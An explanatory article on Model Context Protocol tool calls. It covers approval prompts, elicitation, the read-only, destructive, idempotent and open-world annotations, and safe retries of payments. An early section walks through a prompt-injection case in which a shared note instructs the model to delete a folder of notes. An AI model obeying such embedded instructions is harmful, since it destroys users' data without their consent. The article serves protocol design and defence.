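# Tool annotations and user confirmation of tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

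## How an MCP tool call is made and where a person can stop it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and its maintainers have published five dated revisions of the specification. A developer who wants a chat assistant to read a calendar, query a database or edit a folder of notes can write one MCP program that works with any application that supports the protocol. In their post announcing the July 2026 revision, the maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's connector directory lists over 950 MCP programs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

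Some of these programs only look things up, but others delete files, send messages or spend money, and a language model decides when to use them. MCP lets a program label each of its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. These labels are called annotations, or hints. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any use of a tool. Understanding the labels and the recommendation requires knowing the steps of a single tool call.

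### One call from start to finish

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It runs the model and forwards the model's requests. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere. The host has most of the responsibility. According to the MCP architecture pages, it controls connections, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions so that servers can stay simple.

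Suppose a user has connected a notes server to a desktop assistant and types "delete the note titled old draft". (The server is invented, but its messages follow the specification.) The client must already know which tools the server offers. It learns this by sending a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for the arguments the tool accepts and, optionally, annotations. The notes server might offer `search_notes`, `create_note` and `delete_note`.

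The host places these definitions in the model's context, next to the user's message. Instead of an ordinary reply, the model then produces a structured request to use `delete_note` with the title "old draft". The user supplied the title, but the model picked the tool and filled in the title as its argument, which is why the maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled".

The model has no connection to the server, however. Its request is a piece of output in the host's hands, and the note is safe until the client sends a `tools/call` message. Without its request number and version data, the message looks like this:

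```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "title": "old draft" }
  }
}
```

The server finds the note, deletes it and returns a result, such as the text "Deleted 1 note". The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or picks another tool. If the call fails, for example because two notes share the title, the server returns an error. Clients SHOULD pass such errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. One sentence from a user can therefore lead to several calls, including some the user had no reason to expect.

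Under the design principles on the architecture pages, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the notes server gets only a tool name and a title, so it cannot check whether the user wanted the deletion.

### How honest software produces an unwanted call

The wrong note can be deleted because the model misread the task, even if neither the host nor the server is malicious or broken. For example, a user who types "get rid of the old draft" may mean a paragraph in the note on the screen, while the model takes it to mean a whole note with that title. Every message that follows will be valid, and the server will carry out the call as specified.

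The other cause is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The user's message, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text in the same context, so the model can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from the user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of some shared notes, one of which contains an instruction to delete the rest of the folder. The server returns the note unaltered. If the model follows the instruction, the host receives a `delete_note` request in the same form as one the user wanted.

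The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", in which private data leaves through the arguments of a call. It also recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. Checking the format will not help much against a hostile sentence, which can be valid content for a text field, so safety still depends a good deal on someone noticing the call.

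### Where a person can intervene

The user's first chance to stop a tool call is when adding the server, and for a local server it is also the most important one. A host commonly starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The protocol's maintainers point out in their security guidance that a malicious server of this kind "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It can delete the user's files without waiting for a tool call. A later confirmation prompt for `delete_note` can't prevent this, because such prompts only work if the server acts solely when the host calls it. A remote server doesn't run on the user's machine, but it can still misuse any data and accounts the user gives it access to.

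Once the server is in place, the host can pause after the model requests a tool call and ask the user to approve it before the client sends the `tools/call` message. This is the approval prompt. If the user refuses, the client sends nothing, so the server receives no information about the model's request to delete a note. The approval prompt doesn't require support from the server, so a host can use it for every tool on every server. A host can also skip the prompt and run the call based on a rule, a setting or a classifier's output, which is called auto-approval.

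A person may also be able to stop a call after it has reached the server. The server can delay the deletion and return a question for the host to pass to the user, a feature called elicitation in MCP. The server's developer, who knows which operations do lasting damage, decides when to ask.

MCP includes a way to cancel a request that is still in progress, but cancelling can't undo a deletion that has finished. Whether the note can be recovered depends on the server, which may or may not keep a trash folder.

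### How a server's question reaches the user

Under the July 2026 revision, a server cannot contact the host on its own initiative. The rule in the base protocol of the Model Context Protocol (2026) is that servers "MUST NOT initiate JSON-RPC requests", JSON-RPC being the message format that MCP uses. A server can answer a request, and while it works on one it can send notifications about its progress. So the question has to travel inside an answer. The maintainers call this pattern multi round-trip requests, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* gives its rules. For the note, the exchange would run as follows:

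1. The client sends `tools/call` for `delete_note` with the title "old draft".
2. The server leaves the note alone and returns a result of the type `input_required`. The result contains the question, for example "Delete this note permanently?", and optionally a string named `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to pick up the work again.
3. The first request is now over. The host puts the question to the user.
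4. The client sends the original call again under a new request number, together with the user's answer and an exact copy of the string.
5. The server reads the answer, deletes the note and returns an ordinary result.

In earlier revisions, a server could send its own request to the client while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). This was awkward for operators who spread their traffic over many machines and keep no record of a connection between requests. In a statement that the Model Context Protocol maintainers published with their announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says this is why the company had not supported elicitation. He expects the new pattern to let Supabase's tools ask the user to confirm before running a query that would delete data. This is still a plan, so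 it doesn't show how often users will see such a question.

A server MUST NOT assume that the client will answer its question or repeat the call. If the user closes the laptop when asked to confirm a deletion, the server receives nothing more, and the note survives as long as the server asked before deleting it. A server also may not send a question to a client that has not declared support for elicitation. In that case, the developer must decide in advance whether the tool refuses or runs without confirmation.

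The `requestState` string passes through the client, where someone could alter it, so servers MUST treat it as though an attacker controlled it. They MUST also protect it against tampering if it affects authorization, access to resources or the server's working logic. The maintainers recommend including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request's main parameters. The digest prevents anyone from attaching the state issued for "old draft" to a call that deletes "tax records". These measures do not guarantee that a string works only once, so a server that needs this guarantee has to enforce it itself.

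These measures protect the server's own string, but the user's answer has no comparable protection. The client sends the answer as the value `accept` in a message it writes itself, so the server cannot verify from that message that anyone saw the question.

### "SHOULD always be a human in the loop"

The central sentence on human control of tools has stood in the specification since its first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), and the current *Tools* page repeats it. On grounds of safety and security, the maintainers write that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop", and that this person should be able to refuse a tool call. Three duties for applications accompany it:

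- to provide an interface that makes clear which tools the model can use;
- to show a clear visual sign when the model invokes a tool;
- to present confirmation prompts to the user "for operations", so that a human is in the loop.

Further down the same page, the maintainers recommend that clients ask for confirmation "on sensitive operations". The earlier recommendation seems to cover every operation, while this one covers only some, and the page doesn't list which operations count as sensitive. Deleting a note presumably counts, and searching notes might if the notes are medical. Just before the central sentence, the maintainers state that the protocol does not mandate any specific user interaction model, so whoever builds the host decides what form the prompt takes.

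MCP takes the capitalized words MUST and SHOULD from internet standards, where they have fixed meanings. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions when there are "valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", provided that the implementer first understands and weighs the full implications. A host that deletes the note without asking can therefore still conform to MCP, if its developers had a good reason and weighed the implications. A host that reuses the old request number when it repeats a call does not conform, because that rule uses MUST.

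In the specification's overview, the Model Context Protocol maintainers use stronger wording, stating as a principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words special force only when they appear in all capitals. The maintainers add directly afterwards that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They then say that implementers SHOULD, again in capitals, build robust consent and authorization flows into their applications.

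Bradner reserves words like MUST for requirements that programs need in order to work together, or that limit behaviour that could cause harm, and an unapproved deletion fits the second description well enough. But MCP also suits unattended jobs, such as a script that sorts files overnight, and strictly requiring human approval would put them all outside the standard. That is a plausible reason for the weaker word.

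The stronger word would also have had limited effect, because MCP is a wire protocol and governs only the messages that programs exchange. The `tools/call` message carries the tool's name, its arguments and some data about the client. It is the same whether the user read the request and agreed, clicked without reading, or never saw it. The maintainers could add a field for "the user approved this", but the host would fill it in and the server couldn't verify it. A server can detect a reused request number, but not what the host showed the user. Checking whether a host asks for confirmation before it deletes something therefore requires examining the host.

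### The revisions of the specification

Each revision is named by its date. Because hosts and servers do not all update at the same time, the revision date often determines which of the mechanisms above are available.

- 2024-11-05 is the first revision. It already has tools and the recommendation of a human in the loop.
- 2025-03-26 introduced tool annotations, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log describes as a way to indicate, for example, whether a tool is read-only or destructive.
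- 2025-06-18 introduced elicitation. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for that date presents it as a means for servers to request additional information from users.
- 2025-11-25 extended what servers can request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) includes a mode of elicitation that works through a web address, and the use of tools within sampling, the feature by which a server has the host run the user's model on a prompt that the server supplies.
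- 2026-07-28 made the protocol stateless. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the maintainers removed sessions and the opening handshake, and moved servers' questions into the results of calls. They also deprecated sampling, which will keep working for at least twelve months.

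## What the read-only, destructive and open-world hints mean

A tool's annotations consist of up to five optional fields in its definition. In the schema, the file that defines the format of every MCP message, the Model Context Protocol maintainers give four of the fields a default value, which applies when a server leaves the field out:

| Field | Possible values | Value if omitted |
|---|---|---|
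| `title` | any text | none |
| `readOnlyHint` | true or false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | true or false | true |
| `idempotentHint` | true or false | false |
| `openWorldHint` | true or false | true |

The schema defines the fields as follows:

- `title` is a name for people to read, such as "Delete note" for `delete_note`. A tool can also have a `title` outside its annotations. For display, a host should prefer that outer title, then the one in the annotations, then the tool's plain name.
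- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool may perform destructive updates to its environment, and false if it performs only additive ones.
- `idempotentHint` is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- `openWorldHint` is true if the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities, and false if its domain is closed. A web search tool is open in this sense, while a tool that stores the model's memories is not.

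The maintainers call all of these annotations "hints" because nothing guarantees that they describe the tool correctly. Even an honest developer can have trouble choosing the values, since the schema doesn't define the boundaries of a tool's "environment" or of the "external" world.

### Tools without annotations

A host that follows the schema must assume that an unannotated tool changes things, may destroy data, is not safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call these defaults deliberately cautious in a March 2026 blog post. They keep a dangerous tool from looking safe just because its developer forgot to label it.

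But the defaults make harmless tools look dangerous. One of the schema's examples, `calculate_sum`, adds two numbers. Its definition has no annotations, so the defaults put it in the same class as a tool that wipes a disk.

Each default also applies separately, so a tool whose developer sets only `readOnlyHint` to true still counts as open-world. For example, the page for ChatGPT app developers in OpenAI's *Reference* lists the read-only, destructive and open-world hints as required, but its sample tool sets only the read-only hint. That tool returns a user's private list of saved recipes, yet it counts as open-world under MCP's defaults.

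### Sixteen settings, ten meanings

Four true-or-false hints allow 16 settings, but these have only ten distinct meanings, because the destructive and idempotent hints are "meaningful only when readOnlyHint == false". A tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything, and repeating it changes nothing either. Only the open-world hint still matters for a read-only tool, which leaves two meanings. The other eight come from tools that are not read-only, which can have any combination of the remaining three hints.

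A server can also omit a hint, so each of the four hints has three possible states, which gives 81 possible signatures. The defaults turn each signature into one of the ten meanings. Sixteen signatures describe the worst case, since each hint can either be set to its cautious value or be omitted. Another 27 describe read-only tools, 18 of them open-world and 9 closed. A host should therefore fill in the defaults before it applies any rule to the hints.

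A host should ignore the destructive hint on a read-only tool, but OpenAI's software did not appear to, according to DaleSeo's change note *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations*. The note concerns a server that offers GraphQL operations (GraphQL is a query language for web services). The server had marked its queries as read-only and omitted the destructive hint, which therefore defaulted to true. DaleSeo changed the server to send `destructiveHint: false` with every query.

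A similar problem came up at GitHub, where *Add open world hints for tools* (omgitsads, 2025) proposed setting `openWorldHint` to true on about 60 read-only tools in the company's MCP server. The commenter s-zanella pointed out that this should be redundant, since true is the default, but that some clients treat a missing hint differently from a true one, and so recommended always including the hint, whether true or false. That is sensible advice for the other hints too, because a server that sets all four depends less on how well each host has implemented the defaults.

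### Five tools with their labels

The table applies the schema to five invented tools. Three belong to a notes server like the one described earlier, one sends email, and one runs any statement in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases.

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false | It returns the titles of the user's own notes and changes nothing. |
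| `add_note` | false | false | false | false | It leaves existing notes alone, and a second call adds a second copy. |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false | It removes data, and a second call finds nothing left to remove. |
| `send_email` | false | false by the schema, true by some other definitions | false | true | It erases nothing, but the message goes to an outside person and can't be recalled. |
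| `run_sql` | false | true | false | true | A statement may read one row or delete a whole table, and some databases let it call outside code. |

Published examples agree with several of these rows. *Add documentation for tool annotations*, the first documentation of the hints, gives a file deletion tool the same four values as `delete_note` and a tool for creating database records the same four as `add_note`. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a real counterpart to `run_sql`, the BigQuery database tool `execute_sql`, and gives it the values in the last row.

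The hints don't indicate how much damage a tool can do. `delete_note` and `execute_sql` have the same value for `destructiveHint`, but `delete_note` removes one note per call, while Google's sample statements for `execute_sql` range from deleting one person's rows to dropping an entire dataset.

### Reads that leave a trace

Many programs write something even when they are reading data. A server may log the request or cache the result so that the next request is faster. Whether a tool that does this "modifies its environment" depends on what counts as the environment, and developers have defined it differently.

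IBM's *Tool Annotations* gives the strict answer. It is a guide to ContextForge, IBM's gateway between hosts and MCP servers, and it marks a tool that reads configuration but may modify a cache as neither read-only nor destructive. OpenAI's *Define tools* is also strict and allows `readOnlyHint` only for a tool that "cannot change state". Taken literally, this would exclude any tool that writes a log.

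Google Cloud applies the read-only hint more leniently. It marks BigQuery's `execute_sql_readonly` tool as read-only because the tool accepts only SELECT statements, which retrieve data, although each query also attaches a label to the job and adds a charge to the customer's bill. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) is similarly lenient in annotating all 18 tools of "Everything", MCP's reference server for demonstrations. It marks as read-only a tool that sends progress notifications while simulating a long job. An automated review by Anthropic's Claude called this borderline but defensible, because the tool leaves no lasting change.

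For logs and caches, the lenient reading seems more useful. If writing a log entry disqualified a tool, hardly any tool would be read-only, and the hint wouldn't help a host decide when to ask for confirmation. Charges are harder to dismiss, because none of the hints covers cost. If a model repeats a large query a hundred times, it changes no data, but the customer pays for every run.

A SELECT statement isn't always read-only either. In an earlier version of its BigQuery documentation, Google Cloud restricted `execute_sql` to SELECT but still labelled it destructive, open-world and not read-only. It warned that a query can have side effects if it calls remote functions or user-defined Python functions. A remote function could, for instance, write to another system. The read-only label on the newer SELECT-only tool is therefore accurate only if queries can't trigger such effects.

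A read-only tool can still return data that is harmful to disclose. For example, olaservo marked `get-env`, which returns the environment variables of the server's process, as read-only and closed-world. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables.

### Deleting, overwriting and sending

The schema contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and `destructiveHint: false` means that a tool performs only additive updates. Renaming a note isn't additive, because the old title is lost. On a strict reading, any tool that overwrites something is destructive, even if the user could type the old value back in.

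In practice, developers are less strict. The "Everything" server has a tool that switches simulated log messages on and off. olaservo set the destructive hint to false for every tool on the server, reasoning that none of them deletes or overwrites external data. This is reasonable for an unimportant demonstration setting, though it stretches the schema's wording, since switching something off isn't an addition.

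The definitions differ most clearly on reversible deletions and irreversible messages. For example, `delete_note` might move a note to a trash folder, from which the user can restore it with one click. The note has disappeared from its original folder, so the update is not additive, and under the schema's definition `destructiveHint` is `true`. Under OpenAI's *Define tools*, the hint is for outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse, so its value is `false`. IBM's definition, a warning of "irreversible changes", also gives `false`.

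For `send_email`, the answers are reversed. The tool adds a message to the sender's outbox and the recipient's inbox and deletes nothing, so it is additive by the schema's wording. But it is destructive under OpenAI's definition, because nobody can reliably take back an email. In OpenAI's older *Reference*, which was closer to the schema, the destructive hint meant that a tool may delete or overwrite user data, and the open-world hint covered sending.

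If the server's developer followed the schema, a host that asks for approval only before destructive tools will send the email without asking. The developer can avoid this by setting `destructiveHint` to true for any tool that is destructive under either definition, since an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a message to the wrong person. The host can also ask before running any tool that is open-world and not read-only, which includes `send_email` whichever definition the developer used.

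### What counts as external

The open-world hint concerns both what a tool sends out and what it brings back. `send_email` sends the user's words to someone else. A web search sends out only a short query (which may itself contain private information), but it returns pages written by strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Web search is therefore both read-only and open-world. A host might run it without asking because it changes nothing, but the results still need care. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write in their post that the other three hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask before a call, while this one matters just as much afterwards.

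OpenAI's older definition covered only the outgoing direction: it applied to tools that publish content or reach outside the user's account. The definition in *Define tools* expressly includes read-only actions such as web search. At GitHub, omgitsads was concerned with the incoming direction. The tools in the proposal only read, but nearly all return text written by GitHub's users, and omgitsads thought hosts should be able to warn people about that text. A reviewer asked whether this applied to GitHub's project boards, which might exist only inside paying organizations. omgitsads replied that a project's title and description are free text no matter who can see them, so the hint should be true.

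The same disagreement arises for servers inside a company. Suppose a company runs an MCP server for its internal wiki, which only employees can read and edit. The maintainers acknowledge in their post that "external" might mean anything outside the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Three published positions lead to different labels for the wiki:

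- OpenAI states that a bounded private account or workspace is not open-world merely because someone else hosts it. By this standard the wiki is closed.
- The sales software company Outreach marks all of its MCP tools as open-world because they connect to its own backend, according to Outreach's *tool annotations*. A wiki on another machine would be open for the same reason.
- By omgitsads's reasoning, the wiki is open because any employee can write in it.

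As a result, `openWorldHint: false` may not mean the same thing on two servers. The third position is the most useful for protecting against prompt injection, because the danger depends much more on who can write the text than on where the machine is. For example, a mailbox is a private account with clear boundaries, but anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The maintainers advise treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content.

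By this test, the value for `list_notes` in the table is right only if the user writes all the notes. If other people can share notes with the user, the hint should be true, because one of them could put an instruction for the model in a title.

A smaller question is whether a tool is open-world when it uses MCP's own features to ask the user something or have the host run the user's model. On the "Everything" server, olaservo treats asking the user as closed-world and calling the model as open-world, because the model is usually an outside service.

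### One label for every call

The hints arrive with the list of tools, before the model has filled in any arguments, and a `tools/call` message has no field for them. A tool's hints must therefore cover every call to it.

For `delete_note` this hardly matters, because each call does much the same thing. But `run_sql` can read a table with SELECT or destroy it with DROP, depending on the query string. The schema calls a tool destructive if it *may* perform destructive updates, so the developer has to label the tool by its most harmful call. Google Cloud labels `execute_sql` as destructive, even though setting its `dryRun` argument to true makes BigQuery check the query without running it and return only statistics, such as how much data it would process. A host that looks only at the hints can't distinguish a dry run from a call that drops a table, so it has to either ask the user before every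 query, including harmless ones, or let some harmful ones through.

The usual remedy is to split the tool. OpenAI advises developers to separate operations that differ in permissions, safety risks or confirmation requirements. Google offers `execute_sql_readonly` alongside `execute_sql`, and in the description of `execute_sql` it recommends using the read-only tool where possible. It also has a similar tool for Cloud SQL, another of its database services, which it labels read-only, idempotent, closed-world and not destructive. When the tools are separate, a host can run the read-only one without a prompt and ask for confirmation only before running the other.

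Splitting a tool helps only if the server enforces the split. The read-only tool for Cloud SQL still takes free text, which may contain several statements separated by semicolons. The read-only label doesn't block anything, so the server must make sure that none of these statements writes to the database. BigQuery's read-only tool, for example, returns an error if a query contains no SELECT statement.

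A server can also leave a tool out for some users. *Tools* allows the list of tools to vary with the authorization sent with the request, so a database server could offer `run_sql` only to accounts with permission to change data. For other accounts, the model would never see the tool, and the host would have no calls to it to confirm with the user.

Neither measure helps much with a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands for a user who is authorized to run them. There are too many possible commands to give each kind its own tool. The host has the full arguments before it sends the call, so it could inspect the command, but it would need a way to determine what the command does. A working group on tool annotations, with members from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among others, plans to consider whether servers should determine some annotations at runtime instead of declaring them in advance.

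## The idempotent hint and repeated calls

A tool is idempotent if calling it twice with the same arguments has the same effect as calling it once. A server declares this by setting `idempotentHint` to true. The hint matters most when a host has sent a call and received no reply, because the host must then either retry the call or give up on it.

An idempotent call can still do harm. Deleting a file is idempotent, but the first deletion may destroy a year's work. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the hint as whether one can "safely" call the tool again, but the repeat is safe only in the sense that it does no additional harm. Even that assumes nothing has changed between the calls. If the user deletes "old draft" and then writes a new note with the same title, a late repeat of the first call deletes the new note.

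An idempotent tool doesn't have to give the same reply twice, either. `delete_note` may return "Deleted 1 note" the first time and an error the second time. Munjal, in *Why MCP actions aren’t as safe as you think*, a talk for MCP developers, describes the requirement as the same effect, not the same response. Emails, notifications to other systems and charges on a bill all count as effects. In one of Munjal's examples, a tool that creates or updates a support ticket leaves only one ticket however often it runs, but each run emails the ticket's 14 watchers. Another tool, `ensure_user`, issued a new access key on every call, so three retries locked out three integrations. Munjal doesn't name the systems, and the examples don't show how common such tools are.

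Whether a tool is idempotent often depends on how its arguments are designed. A tool that sets a stock level to 7 is idempotent, while one that adds 1 to the stock level is not.

### An invoice paid twice

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, use the example of a tool that pays invoices. In MCP, it would run as follows:

1. The model requests `pay_invoice`, and the client sends the call.
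2. The server transfers the money.
3. The connection fails before the server's reply reaches the client.
4. The host has no evidence that the payment happened, so it has the client send the call again.
5. The server transfers the money a second time and replies that the payment succeeded.

The host has now recorded one successful payment, but the bank has recorded two. If the connection had failed before step 2, resending the call would have been the right decision, because the invoice would otherwise have stayed unpaid. The host can't tell these cases apart, because in both it sent a call and received no response.

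A correct `idempotentHint: true` would let the host send the call again in either situation, because the server would pay the invoice only if it was still open. The sales software company Outreach expects hosts to use the hint to decide which calls are safe to retry. If the hint is false or missing, a cautious host shouldn't repeat the call automatically, but the hint provides no other way to find out what happened.

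Setting the hint doesn't make a tool idempotent. Munjal's slides include a refund tool that has the hint set to true but pays out on every call. In this case, a host that trusts the hint will do more damage than one that ignores it.

### Idempotency keys and status queries

Some tools can't be idempotent with their ordinary arguments alone. Suppose `send_money` takes only a recipient and an amount. If a user wants to send the same friend €50 twice in one day, the two calls will be identical, and a server that ignores repeated calls will drop the second payment.

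An idempotency key solves this problem. IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft internet standard dated October 2025, describes the key as a unique value that the client generates. It is meant for cases where the client cannot tell whether the server processed its request or whether a retry is safe. The client creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. When the server receives a key for the second time, it returns the stored result without paying again. A new payment gets a new key, even if the recipient and amount are the same.

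Munjal adds that the server must save the key and the effect together. If it crashes after paying but before saving the key, it will pay again on the retry. If the key is one of the tool's arguments and the server handles it properly, the tool also satisfies MCP's definition of idempotence, since two calls with the same arguments have the same key.

AdCP, a protocol for buying and selling advertising through AI agents, requires an idempotency key on calls that change something. Its server library keeps keys for at least 24 hours and rejects a call that reuses a key with different details. MCP has no standard field for such a key. MarlzRana (2026) proposed adding one in *wip*, a draft change to MCP's Python development kit, so that clients could retry after a timeout, but the proposal was closed without being merged. Developers can still add a key to a tool's arguments, but hosts have no standard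 way to recognize it.

This is a particular problem because a language model normally fills in the arguments. Munjal warns that a model may word them differently when it retries. It may also generate a new key, and the server will then treat the retry as a new payment. It is safer for the host to generate the key and resend the stored call, but to do this it must be able to identify which argument is the key.

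The host can also check the outcome of a call with a status query, a separate read-only call that returns, for example, whether an invoice is paid. Munjal advises agent developers to use one before repeating a write. The result must be final, because a server still processing the first call may report "not paid" and complete the payment a second later.

MCP partly supports such queries through tasks. The server returns a handle for a long-running job, and the client uses it to check progress. But Trofimov and Novikov point out that the reply containing the handle can itself get lost, so the same uncertainty arises one request earlier. The July 2026 revision made tasks an optional extension and removed the request for listing them, according to the Model Context Protocol change log. A client that never received the handle therefore can't find it by listing tasks.

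### Retries under the July 2026 revision

Two changes in the July 2026 revision make idempotence more important. The first affects remote servers, which can stream progress notifications followed by the final result. The previous revision allowed a client to resume a broken stream and receive the messages it had missed. The new revision removes this feature, so a broken stream loses the request, and clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID".

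Taken literally, the rule requires a client to repeat a payment if the connection fails before the result arrives. The maintainers probably mean that a client that still wants a result has to send a new request because it can't resume the old one. But the change log makes no exception for tools that change something, and it doesn't mention duplicate effects. Because the repeat has a new request number, the server also can't use the number to recognize it.

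*Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must not send any further messages about the request. If it has already paid the invoice, stopping work doesn't reverse the payment, and the server can't report the payment in reply to the original call.

The second change is that the client now answers a server's question by repeating the original call, so one confirmed operation involves at least two calls even when the network works. Körbächer notes that the server's code starts again from the top on the retry. If a tool pays an invoice and then asks whether to email a receipt, it will pay again when the answer arrives, unless the developer has made it skip the completed step. It is simpler for the tool to ask every question before it makes any lasting changes.

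This can also happen with older clients. According to Model Context Protocol's guide to the Ruby development kit, *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the kit sends these clients an old-style question and then reruns the server's code with the answer, for up to eight rounds.

### Rules and guidance on duplicates

The specification's clearest rule against duplicates leaves it to the server to make a `requestState` string work only once. For destructive operations, Körbächer recommends putting a one-time value in the string and having the server record its use. This works much like an idempotency key that the server creates. If the final reply gets lost and the client sends the same string again, the server can recognize the repeat. But a tool that makes a payment on the first call, without asking anything, never issues a string, so the server can't detect a repeated call this way.

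The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, gives idempotency as an example of a detail that the protocol leaves open. The agency writes that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP" and that responsibility falls to the client side, where developers may implement it badly or overlook it. Munjal argues instead that idempotency exists only if the server enforces it. Munjal is closer to the truth for the invoice, because a client can hold back a retry or attach a key, but only the server can recognize the key and block a second payment.

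The NSA also recommends giving messages an expiry time and protection against replay. An expiry time would help if the first call got stuck in a queue and reached the server after the host had given up on it. Replay protection blocks copies of an old message, but it may let a retry through if the client sends it as a new message. The agency based its guidance on the November 2025 revision, so the guidance doesn't cover the new rule on broken streams.

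### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

A duplicate payment is the first of eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov describe. In each, the effects of tool calls don't fit the outcome of the larger task, even though every call may have worked as intended. For example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It then abandons the trip as too expensive and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

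Three of the anomalies arise when the host doesn't know whether a call took effect and has to act anyway:

- A duplicated effect can result from sending the call again, as with the invoice.
- A missing effect results from assuming that the call worked. The host marks an order as complete, but the payment never went through. Trofimov and Novikov exclude cases where the agent forgot to pay, which they count as planning errors.
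- An orphaned compensation results from trying to undo the call without knowing whether it worked. The host requests a refund for a payment that may never have happened. Trofimov and Novikov count this as an anomaly even if the payment did happen, because the host acted without evidence. A refund tool that first checks for the payment avoids the problem.

Waiting avoids all three but leaves the task unfinished. In a conventional transaction system, the participants settle the question by running a recovery procedure. An outside tool doesn't take part in such a procedure, so the host remains uncertain until the tool offers a way to find out.

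The other five anomalies can occur even when the host knows the outcome of every call:

- An abandoned task leaves something behind, such as the non-refundable flight.
- An effect comes too early, as when an offer letter goes out before the employer has approved the hire.
- A lasting effect depends on a temporary one, as when invitations name a meeting room whose reservation is later cancelled.
- Two independent agents publish incompatible changes to the same file.
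- An outsider acts on something that the agent later withdraws, as when a supplier responds to a cancelled offer.

Trofimov and Novikov compare MCP's annotations with what a host would need to prevent each anomaly. They find that the idempotent hint gives limited help against duplicated effects and that no annotation is enough to prevent the other seven anomalies. A true value means only that repeating the call is safe. The hint doesn't provide an idempotency key, and when its value is false, the host has no safe way to retry.

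The verdict on missing effects may be slightly too strict. If a tool is idempotent, the host can repeat the call until it receives a clear confirmation, and only then mark the order as complete. But the hint doesn't guarantee a clear reply. The server might return "duplicate request" while the first payment is still pending, or after it has failed.

The analysis is theoretical, and Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs to future work. They also took a census of the annotations on 98,291 tools but didn't call any of them, so their results don't show how often duplicate payments or messages occur.

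### Whether one approval covers a retry

Suppose the user approved the first payment but the reply never arrived. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the retry that carries a user's answer as an independent request, but they don't specify in their rules for it whether it needs a new approval. No host maker appears to have published a rule on this either.

Whether the host should ask for approval again should depend on what the retry can do. If the server has so far only asked a question, the second call carries out the operation the user approved, and another approval prompt would add little. After a lost reply, the retry could cause a second payment when the user agreed to only one. The first approval reasonably covers the retry if the tool is reliably idempotent or if the retry has the same key and the server honours it. Otherwise the host should explain that the outcome is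 unknown and let the user check before deciding. Munjal similarly advises developers to make an action confirmable if they can't make it idempotent.

An approval can also become outdated, which Körbächer gives as one reason for the expiry time in `requestState`. For example, a user who approved a payment on Monday may have paid the invoice by hand on Tuesday.

A host can apply such a rule only to retries it controls. Munjal counts five layers of software that may each retry on their own. If two layers below the approval prompt each make up to three attempts, a single approval can lead to nine calls. When the model tries again, its call looks like a new request, so the host may show a second prompt for the same invoice without any sign that the first payment may have succeeded. Munjal recommends making one layer responsible for all retries. The host seems the best choice because it has both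 the user's approval and the history of the call.

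## How many servers annotate their tools

A host can only use hints that servers send. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers call coverage "uneven" because many servers ship without annotations, but they give no figures. Two studies from the summer of 2026 provide some. Both start from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, and then request tool lists from the servers. The studies measure what servers declare about their tools. They can't test whether those declarations are true, because neither study ran any tool that could change something.

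### A random sample of local servers

The servers that are easiest to get running tend to be popular and well maintained, so studying only those can make annotations look more common than they are. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) avoided this by drawing servers at random. The registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Of these, 7,258 were active servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 of them, launched each once without credentials or repairs, and requested its list of tools.

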